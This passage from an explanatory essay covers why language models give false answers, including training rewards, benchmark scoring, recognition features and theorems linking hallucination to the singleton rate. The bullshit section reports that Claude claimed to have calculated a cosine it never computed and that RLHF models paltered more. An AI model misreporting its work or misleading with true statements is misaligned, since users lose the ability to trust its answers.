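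The trivia experiment shows how fine-tuning can change this default to "I don't know." A copy of the model that learned the true answer to every fine-tuning question was wrong more often as the test questions became less familiar. Another copy learned to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third copy saw just as many "I don't know" labels, but assigned regardless of familiarity, and its later use of the phrase did not depend on familiarity either.

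Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours those that get a higher reward. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a random guess on a question with four options scored −1.75 on average (1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 3). When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was the better choice, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. It increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

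Developers often get such rewards from a reward model, a second model that rates answers, and it can also be unreliable on unfamiliar subjects. When all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training were correct answers, it learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct whether they were or not. A chatbot trained on these ratings would be rewarded for made-up answers that sound plausible. Kang and colleagues found that overrating answers did more harm than underrating them, and that training reward models to avoid overrating unfamiliar material led to more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

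The amount of fine-tuning also matters. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI reports that Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on new information can at first make false answers rarer, but later makes them more common. Blind guessing can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots that invented titles for Kalai's dissertation gave titles from machine learning, so their guesses depended on whom the question was about. The default better explains why a model answers at all than what it says.

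### How a model recognises a name

The copy of Llama 2 that output "I don't know" mostly for unfamiliar questions must have had some internal signal of what was unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in other models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers can often tell what a component responds to by looking at the texts that activate it.

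Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's open Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They acknowledge that these labels are imperfect, because a model can guess a fact about an entity it doesn't know. Some components of the models were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one responded to the film "12 Angry Men" and another to the invented title "20 Angry Men". The same two components also distinguished known from unknown players, cities and songs.

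The researchers then changed the activity of these components while the model was answering. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1.

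Ferrando and colleagues found the components in the base model, before any chat training, yet changing them altered refusals in the chat model. This suggests that a model learns to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and that chat training then connects this ability to refusing. A pretrained model that names a sport for Michael Batkin may therefore already have detected that the name is unfamiliar, but nothing in pretraining requires it to withhold an answer.

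They also found that the parts of the network that look up facts about a name attend less to an unknown name than to a known one. The rest of the question presumably then influences the answer more, which would help explain why the answer is still of the right type.

#### When recognition misfires

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features (much the same as Ferrando's components) is active by default, and unfamiliar names strengthen it. A second group, the "known answer" features, responds to familiar people and topics and suppresses the first. Michael Jordan's name activates this second group, so the model answers "Basketball", but Michael Batkin's does not, and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random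 sport, sometimes chess.

The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. Several of the "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, who is less famous and co-wrote the study.

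The recognition features respond largely to the name, not to the particular fact in question. A model that has read enough about someone to recognize their name will usually know many facts about them, but it may not know a well-known person's little-known birthday or dissertation. A model that declines to answer about strangers may therefore still invent facts about people it has heard of, and a reader can't infer from its refusal to answer about Batson that it knew what it said about Karpathy.

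Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of this mechanism. They had to make changes to the features that were large compared with normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why tests reward guessing

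If post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", developers could do more of it, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best candidate has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and it scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

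The formal proof has to show that, whatever the model believes, at least one answer has a nonzero chance of being correct. The list of plausible answers is finite, and at least one of them would score the point. The probabilities that each answer is correct must therefore add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero. Abstaining scores zero, so the best response is always one of the other answers, even if its chance of being correct is only 1 in 365. But if a wrong answer loses a point, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%.

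Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests from four leaderboards, including SWE-bench, a set of software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for "I don't know". In WildBench, another language model rates answers from 1 to 10. An answer that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations should get 5 or 6, so a made-up answer can still score higher than "I don't know".

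Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA. The comparison shows what such scores can leave out. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the first three.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 43% | 21% |
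| Right minus wrong (percentage points) | −4.8 | −56.2 |

A reader who has just received an answer cares about the share of given answers that are right, which is twice as high for GPT-5-mini as for the older o4-mini, even though o4-mini scores better on accuracy, the usual headline figure. An equally fitting answer is stronger evidence of truth when it comes from a model that often declines to answer. OpenAI's earlier figures, which Kalai's team did not produce for this comparison, show a similar pattern, with 22% right and 26% wrong for GPT-5-mini against 24% and 75% for o4-mini.

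When the instructions gave credit only for correct answers and told the model to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. That was slightly more accurate than o4-mini under the same instructions, so GPT-5-mini's lower score before was not due to knowing less. The change in instructions added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was right.

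Another experiment, from February 2026, shows how a test can discourage a useful safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and withheld the answer if the two attempts disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it reduced accuracy too, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A company that wanted the highest accuracy would leave the safeguard out. If the test had deducted a point for each error, the safeguard would have raised Gemini's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

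The proof shows which behaviour a test rewards, but not how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from tests. Companies care about more than test scores, as shown by how often GPT-5-mini declines to answer, and Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucinations have become much rarer since the early models. Still, a developer who reduces guessing will usually score lower on the best-known tests.

### Is it bullshit?

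In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word for speech produced with indifference to the truth. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that "bullshit" describes a chatbot's false statements more accurately and usefully than the usual terms do. They distinguish soft bullshit from hard bullshit. Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that soft bullshit is anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing.

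Anthropic has applied Frankfurt's word "bullshit" to an answer from its own model, Claude. When researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes gave an answer and claimed to have calculated it, but they found no trace of a calculation inside the model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure indifference to truth with a "Bullshit Index". It found more indifference in models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, also became more frequent.

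If a chatbot produces statements without regard for their truth, a reader can't assume there are good reasons behind them, as they could with a sincere person, and should give a confident tone very little weight.

But an answer can be evidence even if the model is indifferent to the truth. Frankfurt wrote that "bullshit need not be false", in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. A thermometer's reading is good evidence of the temperature because it depends on the temperature, even though a thermometer can't care about the truth. A grounded answer similarly depends on the facts, while an ungrounded one does not, so calling both bullshit hides the difference that matters most to the reader.

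Some philosophers object to describing models as bullshitters. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that models can bullshit, in the sense of answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that they need not do so if they have suitable guardrails, and that the tendency varies from model to model. The recognition mechanism supports this, because it makes a model's willingness to answer depend partly on whether it has information. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, by a researcher who has also published an academic rebuttal, argues that the charge misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was moral. Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes judging bullshit by the quality of a model's outputs instead of its attitude to truth, which is closer to the track record a reader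 needs.

### Or a shameless guess?

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares models to students taking an exam. Many students guess on multiple-choice questions, but few would write "John Smith" whenever a history test asks for a name they don't know. Alexander estimates that the name fits about one person in 10,000, so writing it would occasionally earn a point, but it would be embarrassing. Embarrassment doesn't stop models from guessing, and their pretraining consists entirely of predictions. Even the best model can do little better than "Smith" when a text reads "I went out with my friend Mr." and the next word is a surname. On this view, a false answer is the model's "real best guess".

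Given this description, it is better to ask how good a guess of this kind usually is than whether the model is honest. The formula in the previous section calls this c. It is tiny for guesses about a friend's surname and may be high for guesses about a village church.

The exam comparison is weaker as an account of pretraining. Alexander writes that training rewards correct guesses and does not punish wrong ones. An Astral Codex Ten reader pointed out in reply that pretraining scores the probabilities a model gives to all possible next words, not a single choice. Giving "Smith" all the probability would therefore be a very bad strategy. The model does best by giving each surname a probability that matches how often it occurs.

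The misleading step comes afterwards, when the software picks one surname and prints it without its probability. The software may also pick a less likely name than the model's best guess. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which can't all have been its best guess.

People also dispute whether a model knows it is guessing. Alexander thinks it does, and cites research in which features related to deception were active while a model hallucinated. Some readers were unconvinced and preferred the word "confabulation", which psychologists use for false memories produced without intent to deceive. They noted that brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when the person can't tell them apart, so an internal difference does not prove awareness.

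Ferrando and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma 2. The model had components that distinguished known from unknown names, but it still leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity.

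## Why do errors rise where the training data is thin?

A model has only a 1 in 365 chance of correctly guessing a birthday that its training text never gave. Its error rate on birthdays therefore depends mostly on how often people ask for one that the text left out. Nobody can list the missing birthdays, but we can estimate how often people will ask for them.

### Estimating what the text left out

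Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. This share, 20%, is called the singleton rate. According to the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, the chance that the next such statement is about someone new is also 20%. Statisticians call the true value of this chance the missing mass.

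The estimate works because the next statement to arrive is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the 1,000. Of those 1,000 statements, 200 are about a person who appears in no other statement, so a statement picked at random has a 20% chance of having a subject absent from the other 999. The next statement is compared with 1,000 earlier statements instead of 999, so its chance of having a new subject is about the same.

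The estimate is rough for small texts. Kalai and colleagues give a guarantee of its accuracy that holds however unevenly the text mentions people. With 1,000 statements, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the missing mass at least 95% of the time. With a million statements, it is within about half a point.

A model may have learned the birthdays of all 200 people who appear once, but a text that mentions so many people only once has probably left out many others like them.

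The singleton rate varies with the kind of fact. As an invented example, 10 of 1,000 statements about film stars' birthdays might be about people who appear only once, compared with 700 of 1,000 statements from local obituaries. The obituaries are thin training data in this sense. A new question of the same kind would be about someone absent from the training data 1% of the time for film stars and 70% of the time for people in the obituaries.

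Collecting more text does not necessarily solve the problem, because the added text also mentions people who had not appeared before. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that when a few subjects are very common and most are rare, the share that appears exactly once often stays constant as the text grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

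### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" works well. But if the same program wrote sentences like this by itself, nearly all of them would be false, because very few people eat any particular lunch at any particular place on a given day.

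Kalai and Vempala's theorem puts a number on this for calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast gave a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, they compare the probability the model gives each statement with how often it appears in real text. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of 1 in 10,000, those statements together should make up a tenth of real text.

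This condition applies to groups of statements, so a model can meet it while most of what it writes is false. Suppose 1% of real text about birthdays concerns one person, whose birthday the model doesn't know. The model can spread that 1% evenly over the 365 possible dates. The 365 statements then have the right total probability, but 364 of them are false.

In the text with 1,000 birthdays, about 20% of new statements would concern people who do not appear in that text. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements about such people, and 364/365 of that goes to wrong dates. Its error rate is then about 19.9%, even if it has memorised the text perfectly. The mixture formula for the chance that an answer is true gives the same error rate if g, the chance that the model is grounded, is 80%, r is 1 and c is 1/365.

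Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the theorem is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

and it holds with a probability of at least 99% for any method of training. Miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated, on a scale from 0 to 1. The next term is small if there are vastly more false statements of the relevant kind than true ones. The last term allows for the error in the Good-Turing estimate and shrinks as the number of training documents, n, grows.

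The guarantee is stronger for some facts than for others. There are far more plausible but nonexistent book references than real ones, so the third term is close to zero for them. For birthdays there are only 364 false dates for each true one, so the term is 300/364, or about 0.82. Subtracting this from a singleton rate of 20% gives a negative number, so this version of the theorem guarantees nothing about birthdays, though a later version does.

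#### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. They also assume that the documents are drawn independently from a world that does not change, and that the model writes without a prompt. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it really is. Errors in the training text, for example, would probably raise the hallucination rate.

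Kalai and Vempala's most important assumption, which they call regularity, is that, given the training text, all the statements it did not contain are equally likely to be true. This means that no pattern links the known facts to the unknown ones. They call such facts arbitrary. Someone who eats the same lunch in the same place every day breaks the assumption, because a model could learn the habit and correctly predict next Tuesday's lunch.

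Real facts rarely satisfy regularity exactly. Even for birthdays, learning that someone was born on 10 September rules out the other 364 dates for that person. Kalai and Vempala therefore prove a weaker version that allows some unseen statements to be up to r times as likely as average. The guarantee weakens as r grows and becomes useless if many of the facts are predictable.

They also show that the minimum cannot be much higher in general. They describe a simple method that memorises every fact in the training text and divides the missing mass equally among all unseen statements. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate. The method would be useless as a language model, but it shows that calibration alone does not force a higher error rate.

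Chatbots make some errors that the theorem does not predict. Books and articles usually appear several times in training text, since their authors list them on web pages and CVs and other writers cite them. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may not have enough capacity to store all those titles along with everything else. Thin data is therefore one cause of false answers, but models can also give them about fairly well-documented subjects.

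### From judging answers to writing them

Kalai and colleagues later showed, more generally, that a calibrated model that cannot reliably judge whether a text is valid will also make errors when it writes text.

Kalai and colleagues begin their proof with a set of plausible texts, which they divide into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For hallucinations, the errors are plausible texts that contain at least one falsehood. Every text in V and E is plausible by definition, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and plausibility cannot show which group a text belongs to. Kalai and colleagues add that the result still holds if the model can also write nonsense, as long as nonsense counts as an error.

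The judging task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test texts are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are drawn at random from the errors. To use a language model as the judge, we look up the probability that it gives to each text. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

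err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the share of errors among the texts that the model writes.
- err_iiv is the share of test texts that the model misjudges in the Is-It-Valid task.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above 1/|E| and how often those same texts occur in real text.

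Suppose real text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones. The model gives each birthday it has learned a probability of 1/1,000, far above the threshold of 1/364,000. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads the same 1/1,000 over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold.

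When judging statements, this model rejects all the false ones but also the 200 true ones it hasn't learned. These make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model is calibrated, so δ is 0, and |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 19.7% when the model writes. The actual rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of what the model writes is about the 200 people it hasn't learned about, and nearly all of that is wrong.

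#### Why the proof works

One of the two kinds of mistake a judge can make is accepting a false text. This happens only if the model gave that text a probability above 1/|E|. Errors make up half the test, so the text appears there with probability 1/(2|E|). The model therefore writes the false text at least twice as often as it misjudges it on the test, which explains the 2 in the formula.

If the judge rejects a true text, the model gave it too little probability. A calibrated model must still give the texts below the threshold, together, as much probability as they have in real text. The true texts among them can account for little of this probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all the rest must go to false texts.

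Pretraining tends to produce calibration at this threshold. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too little total probability, multiplying all of their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that change. But δ can be large for a model that does not imitate real text. For example, a program that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. The formula allows this because real text does not consist almost entirely of "I don't know", so the program's δ is large.

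#### Spelling, counting and birthdays

The comparison with judging helps explain why models make some kinds of error and not others. OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives "Greetings. How can I help?" as a valid text and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" as an error. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so the error rate in judging validity (err_iiv) is close to zero here, and the formula does not imply that the model must make spelling mistakes.

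The preprint also gives as examples the valid statement that Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1 and the invalid statement that Colin Merivale's is 8/29. A judge that has never seen Merivale's birthday can only guess, so err_iiv is high for statements like these.

Errors in counting letters have a different cause. The preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1, which anyone who can see the letters can work out. The model had trouble because it received the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A better model can fix this kind of error without new facts, but it would need new facts to get Merivale's birthday right.

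#### The singleton rate again

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a new version of Kalai and Vempala's result that includes questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer. A singleton is now a question that the training text answers exactly once. If sr is the singleton rate, N the number of training examples and |E_c| the number of wrong answers to question c, then with a probability of at least 99%

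err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point, which is far better than the 82 points in the earlier theorem. With a billion training examples, the third term is also about half a point. If 20% of them are singletons, a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that is wrong at most about 20% of the time in this case, so the minimum is close to the best possible. With only 1,000 examples, however, the third term is larger than 2 and the guarantee is empty. The small corpus illustrates the idea but is too small for the theorem.

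The proof depends on a step that also explains why a plausible answer about an unseen person is not evidence of truth. Kalai and colleagues observe that the trained model does not depend on the answers to questions missing from its training text. We can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. The model could not have learned them, so it judges answers to such questions no better than a coin toss, whatever method its developers used.

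The resulting figure of about 20% is an average. A model that has memorised its training text is almost never wrong about the people in it and nearly always wrong about everyone else, so the average rises with the singleton rate.

### Does giving up calibration help?

Both theorems subtract miscalibration, so a badly calibrated model might seem able to avoid falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026) examine this possibility in *Innovation*. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements that were not in its training text, and its innovation rate is the total probability it gives to those statements.

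Kalai and Vempala's framework assumes that everything in the training text is true, so a model that writes a falsehood must have innovated by going beyond that text. Das and Srivastava prove that the reverse nearly always holds too. Let K be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of possible statements missing from the training text. If these unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, each is true with a probability of at most K/|U|. There is therefore a probability of at least 1 − K/|U| that a model that innovates has some chance of writing a falsehood, whether or not it is calibrated.

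A reader can learn little from this result alone, because the rate of hallucination is what matters in practice, and "some probability" might be one in a trillion. Kalai and Vempala had already noted that most language models give every possible string at least a tiny probability, so all of these models can hallucinate in principle.

Das and Srivastava therefore also prove minimum rates. If ε is the chance that we accept of the guarantee failing, then with a probability of at least 1 − ε

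hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / (ε × |U|))

Suppose there are 365,000 possible statements, of which 1,000 are true, and the training text contained 800 of the true ones. If 20% of the statements the model produces were not in that text, there is at least a 95% chance that its hallucination rate is 18.9% or higher, which would mean that almost all of its new statements are false.

Another of their results holds with an even higher probability, 99.7% in this example, but guarantees only the innovation rate divided by K + 1, which is 0.02%. The proof covers two cases. If the model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of it falls on falsehoods because so few new statements are true. If it concentrates its probability on one new statement, that statement is almost certainly false because the model cannot pick out a true one.

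These results also show that more training text can reduce how often a model needs to say something new, but the new statements it does make are still mostly false. When Kalai and Vempala assume only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, their guarantee weakens as the training text grows. In the example, it no longer guarantees anything after about 360 documents, so enough text might still eliminate hallucinations. They rule this out by also assuming that each unseen statement would, on average, appear equally often in real text. Das and Srivastava rule it out without that further assumption.

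Without Kalai and Vempala's extra assumption, the guarantee based on the missing mass is much weaker, because the missing mass has to be divided by K + 1. With K = 1,000 facts and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is less than 0.02%, even for a calibrated model. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is therefore still more informative where that assumption is reasonable.

Das and Srivastava also tested the link between innovation and hallucination on simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews and counted how many of the generated texts were new. A human judge and four language models then decided whether each text could be a review. The share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But this test only measures whether a text looks like a review, so a fluent chatbot would pass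 it easily even if everything it said about the product was made up.

### Testing the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory more directly by training models on facts whose frequency they controlled. For the simplest models, each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, all taken from IMDb. They changed the singleton rate by repeating some facts more than others. They drew 10,000 training statements and had each model generate 10,000 of its own.

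These models chose each item in the list based only on the item before it. They can go from an actor to a real co-star, and then from the co-star to a film that the actor was not in. The whole statement is then false, even though each step has a precedent in the training data.

As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The theory subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate in this experiment, so the hallucination rate did not reach 100%. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the data and with the type and size of the model, so they treat the theory as a guide to the direction of the effect. A singleton rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of a chatbot's answers will be wrong.

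They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject of study, job and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models hallucinated less and learned faster when fewer of the biographies were singletons.

The researchers also deliberately miscalibrated some models. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training, the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. This agrees with the theory, since the model became overconfident about certain facts and produced uncertain ones less often. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, the same late repetition increased hallucinations. Repeating biographies at the start of training instead reduced hallucinations by 8% to 10%.

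The 40% reduction applies to biographies the model wrote when it could pick the person. Miao and Kearns also asked for particular facts, such as a named person's birthday. On these questions, the T5 model's accuracy stayed about the same after the extra repetition but kept improving slowly without it. A model can make fewer false statements by keeping to people its training data covers well, but that doesn't help a reader who asks about someone else.

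### Where the theorems do not apply

All of the minimum rates based on the missing mass depend on calibration, which post-training can change. OpenAI's preprint describes a program with a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold. It outputs "I don't know" for everything else, so it never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text because people write about far more than its database covers. Das and Srivastava's results also allow for such a program, provided that "I don't know" appeared in its training text, because it then produces no new statements.

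The preprint therefore rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, except for models that have only been pretrained. How much post-training reduces hallucinations has to be measured and cannot be predicted from the singleton rate.

The theorems also assume that people's questions resemble the training text. If 20% of the birthday statements in the text are singletons, the 20% figure applies to questions that ask about people in proportion to how often the text mentions them. Someone who asks only about film stars will see fewer errors, while someone who asks a chatbot about an ancestor because they could find nothing elsewhere will see more, since hard-to-find facts are often stated in few texts. Kalai and colleagues likewise say that error rates may be even higher if the questions do not match the training data.

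Finally, a model can correctly state some facts that are missing from its training text. Perhaps nobody had written that 17 is less than 124,398 until Kalai and Vempala used it as an example, but a model that has learned how numbers work can still state it correctly. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls such facts systematic, because their truth follows from underlying rules, and distinguishes them from arbitrary facts, which a model has to learn from observations.

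Many facts are partly systematic, so a guess about them can do better than the theorems suggest. Even the tuna sandwich example supports an inference. If a text reports that Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday, it follows that she has eaten there at least once. Under Das and Srivastava's definitions, the inferred statement would be a hallucination if the source of the training text never made it, because they define a fact as something the source might state.

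## How often are answers about rare or nonexistent subjects false?

Researchers have to test a finished chatbot to find out how often it is wrong about subjects its training text barely covers. They need to measure separately how often it answers and how often its answers are false, as the comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini showed.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for 13 models from 2024. It used 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia pages, such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?", and questions about things that do not exist, such as a printer from the invented brand JetPrintIMIO. The table shows four of the models. The "wrong, of all questions" column can be calculated from the two columns before it.

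| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of all questions | Described a nonexistent thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 43.3% | 42.3% |

When Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o answered the Wikipedia questions, each was wrong about half the time. Llama gave false answers to only 8% of the full set, against 43% for GPT-4o, because it declined most of the questions.

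### Counting mentions

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) compared models' accuracy on questions with the number of training documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more such documents, and the evidence suggested that the documents caused the improvement. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

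Most companies do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count the documents that mention a subject. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues instead measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Popular subjects probably appear more often on the web, and so in training text. The questions, a set called PopQA, were generated from the public database Wikidata. Models did poorly on questions about less popular subjects.

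Page views are a rough substitute for how often a model saw a fact in training. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia alone, after marking some 400 million mentions of people, places and things in it, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. Accuracy on PopQA tracked the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer more closely than it tracked page views or mentions of the subject alone. This makes sense, because a text can mention a botanist a hundred times without giving a birthday.

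The models of Gottesman and colleagues got 7.4% of the questions right in PopQA, which consists mostly of rare facts, and 66% right when the subject and answer often appeared together. These models had no post-training and simply completed a sentence, so nearly all their failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones. Increasing model size improved accuracy on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but had little effect on rarer ones. The largest model had only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), so this may not hold for much larger models.

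A model can also get a famous subject wrong when the question uses an unfamiliar name for it. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models for the same facts under different names. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Differences in spelling or punctuation had little effect, while nicknames and abbreviations changed the result more often. For the models with public training text, accuracy rose with mentions of the person under any name and with mentions of the particular name in the question. Each correlated only weakly with accuracy, at most 0.2, when the other was held constant.

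#### A formula for invented references

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, related errors to both the size of a model and the amount of text on a topic. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service to look the references up. Each reference received a score between 0 and 1 for being real, correctly cited and relevant. For 16 models of known size, the scores roughly followed the formula

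quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the model's number of parameters and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and rises as the number does. The best fit had α = 1.48 and β = 0.46. If a topic has only a tenth as much literature, the model must therefore be about twice as large to reach the same quality (10 to the power of 0.46/1.48 is 2.05).

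The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the dropout topic, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

These low scores come almost entirely from bad references, since the instructions asked for only a list and just one of the 912 requests was refused. But a topic with 32 works also has far fewer correct references, so the question is harder even for a model that can recall all of its training text. OpenAlex counts are only a substitute for counts of the training text, and the formula leaves about 40% of the variation in scores unexplained. Smith co-founded the checking service, but the other four researchers tested it against human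 ratings and found that it never accepted an invented reference.

The smallest models mostly repeated a few familiar items. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in all 24 topics.

The pattern is similar for individual academic papers. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of computer science papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word, and was less accurate for papers with fewer. Here too the instructions effectively prevented the model from answering "I don't know", so the study measured its errors when it had to answer.

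#### What the wrong answers are like

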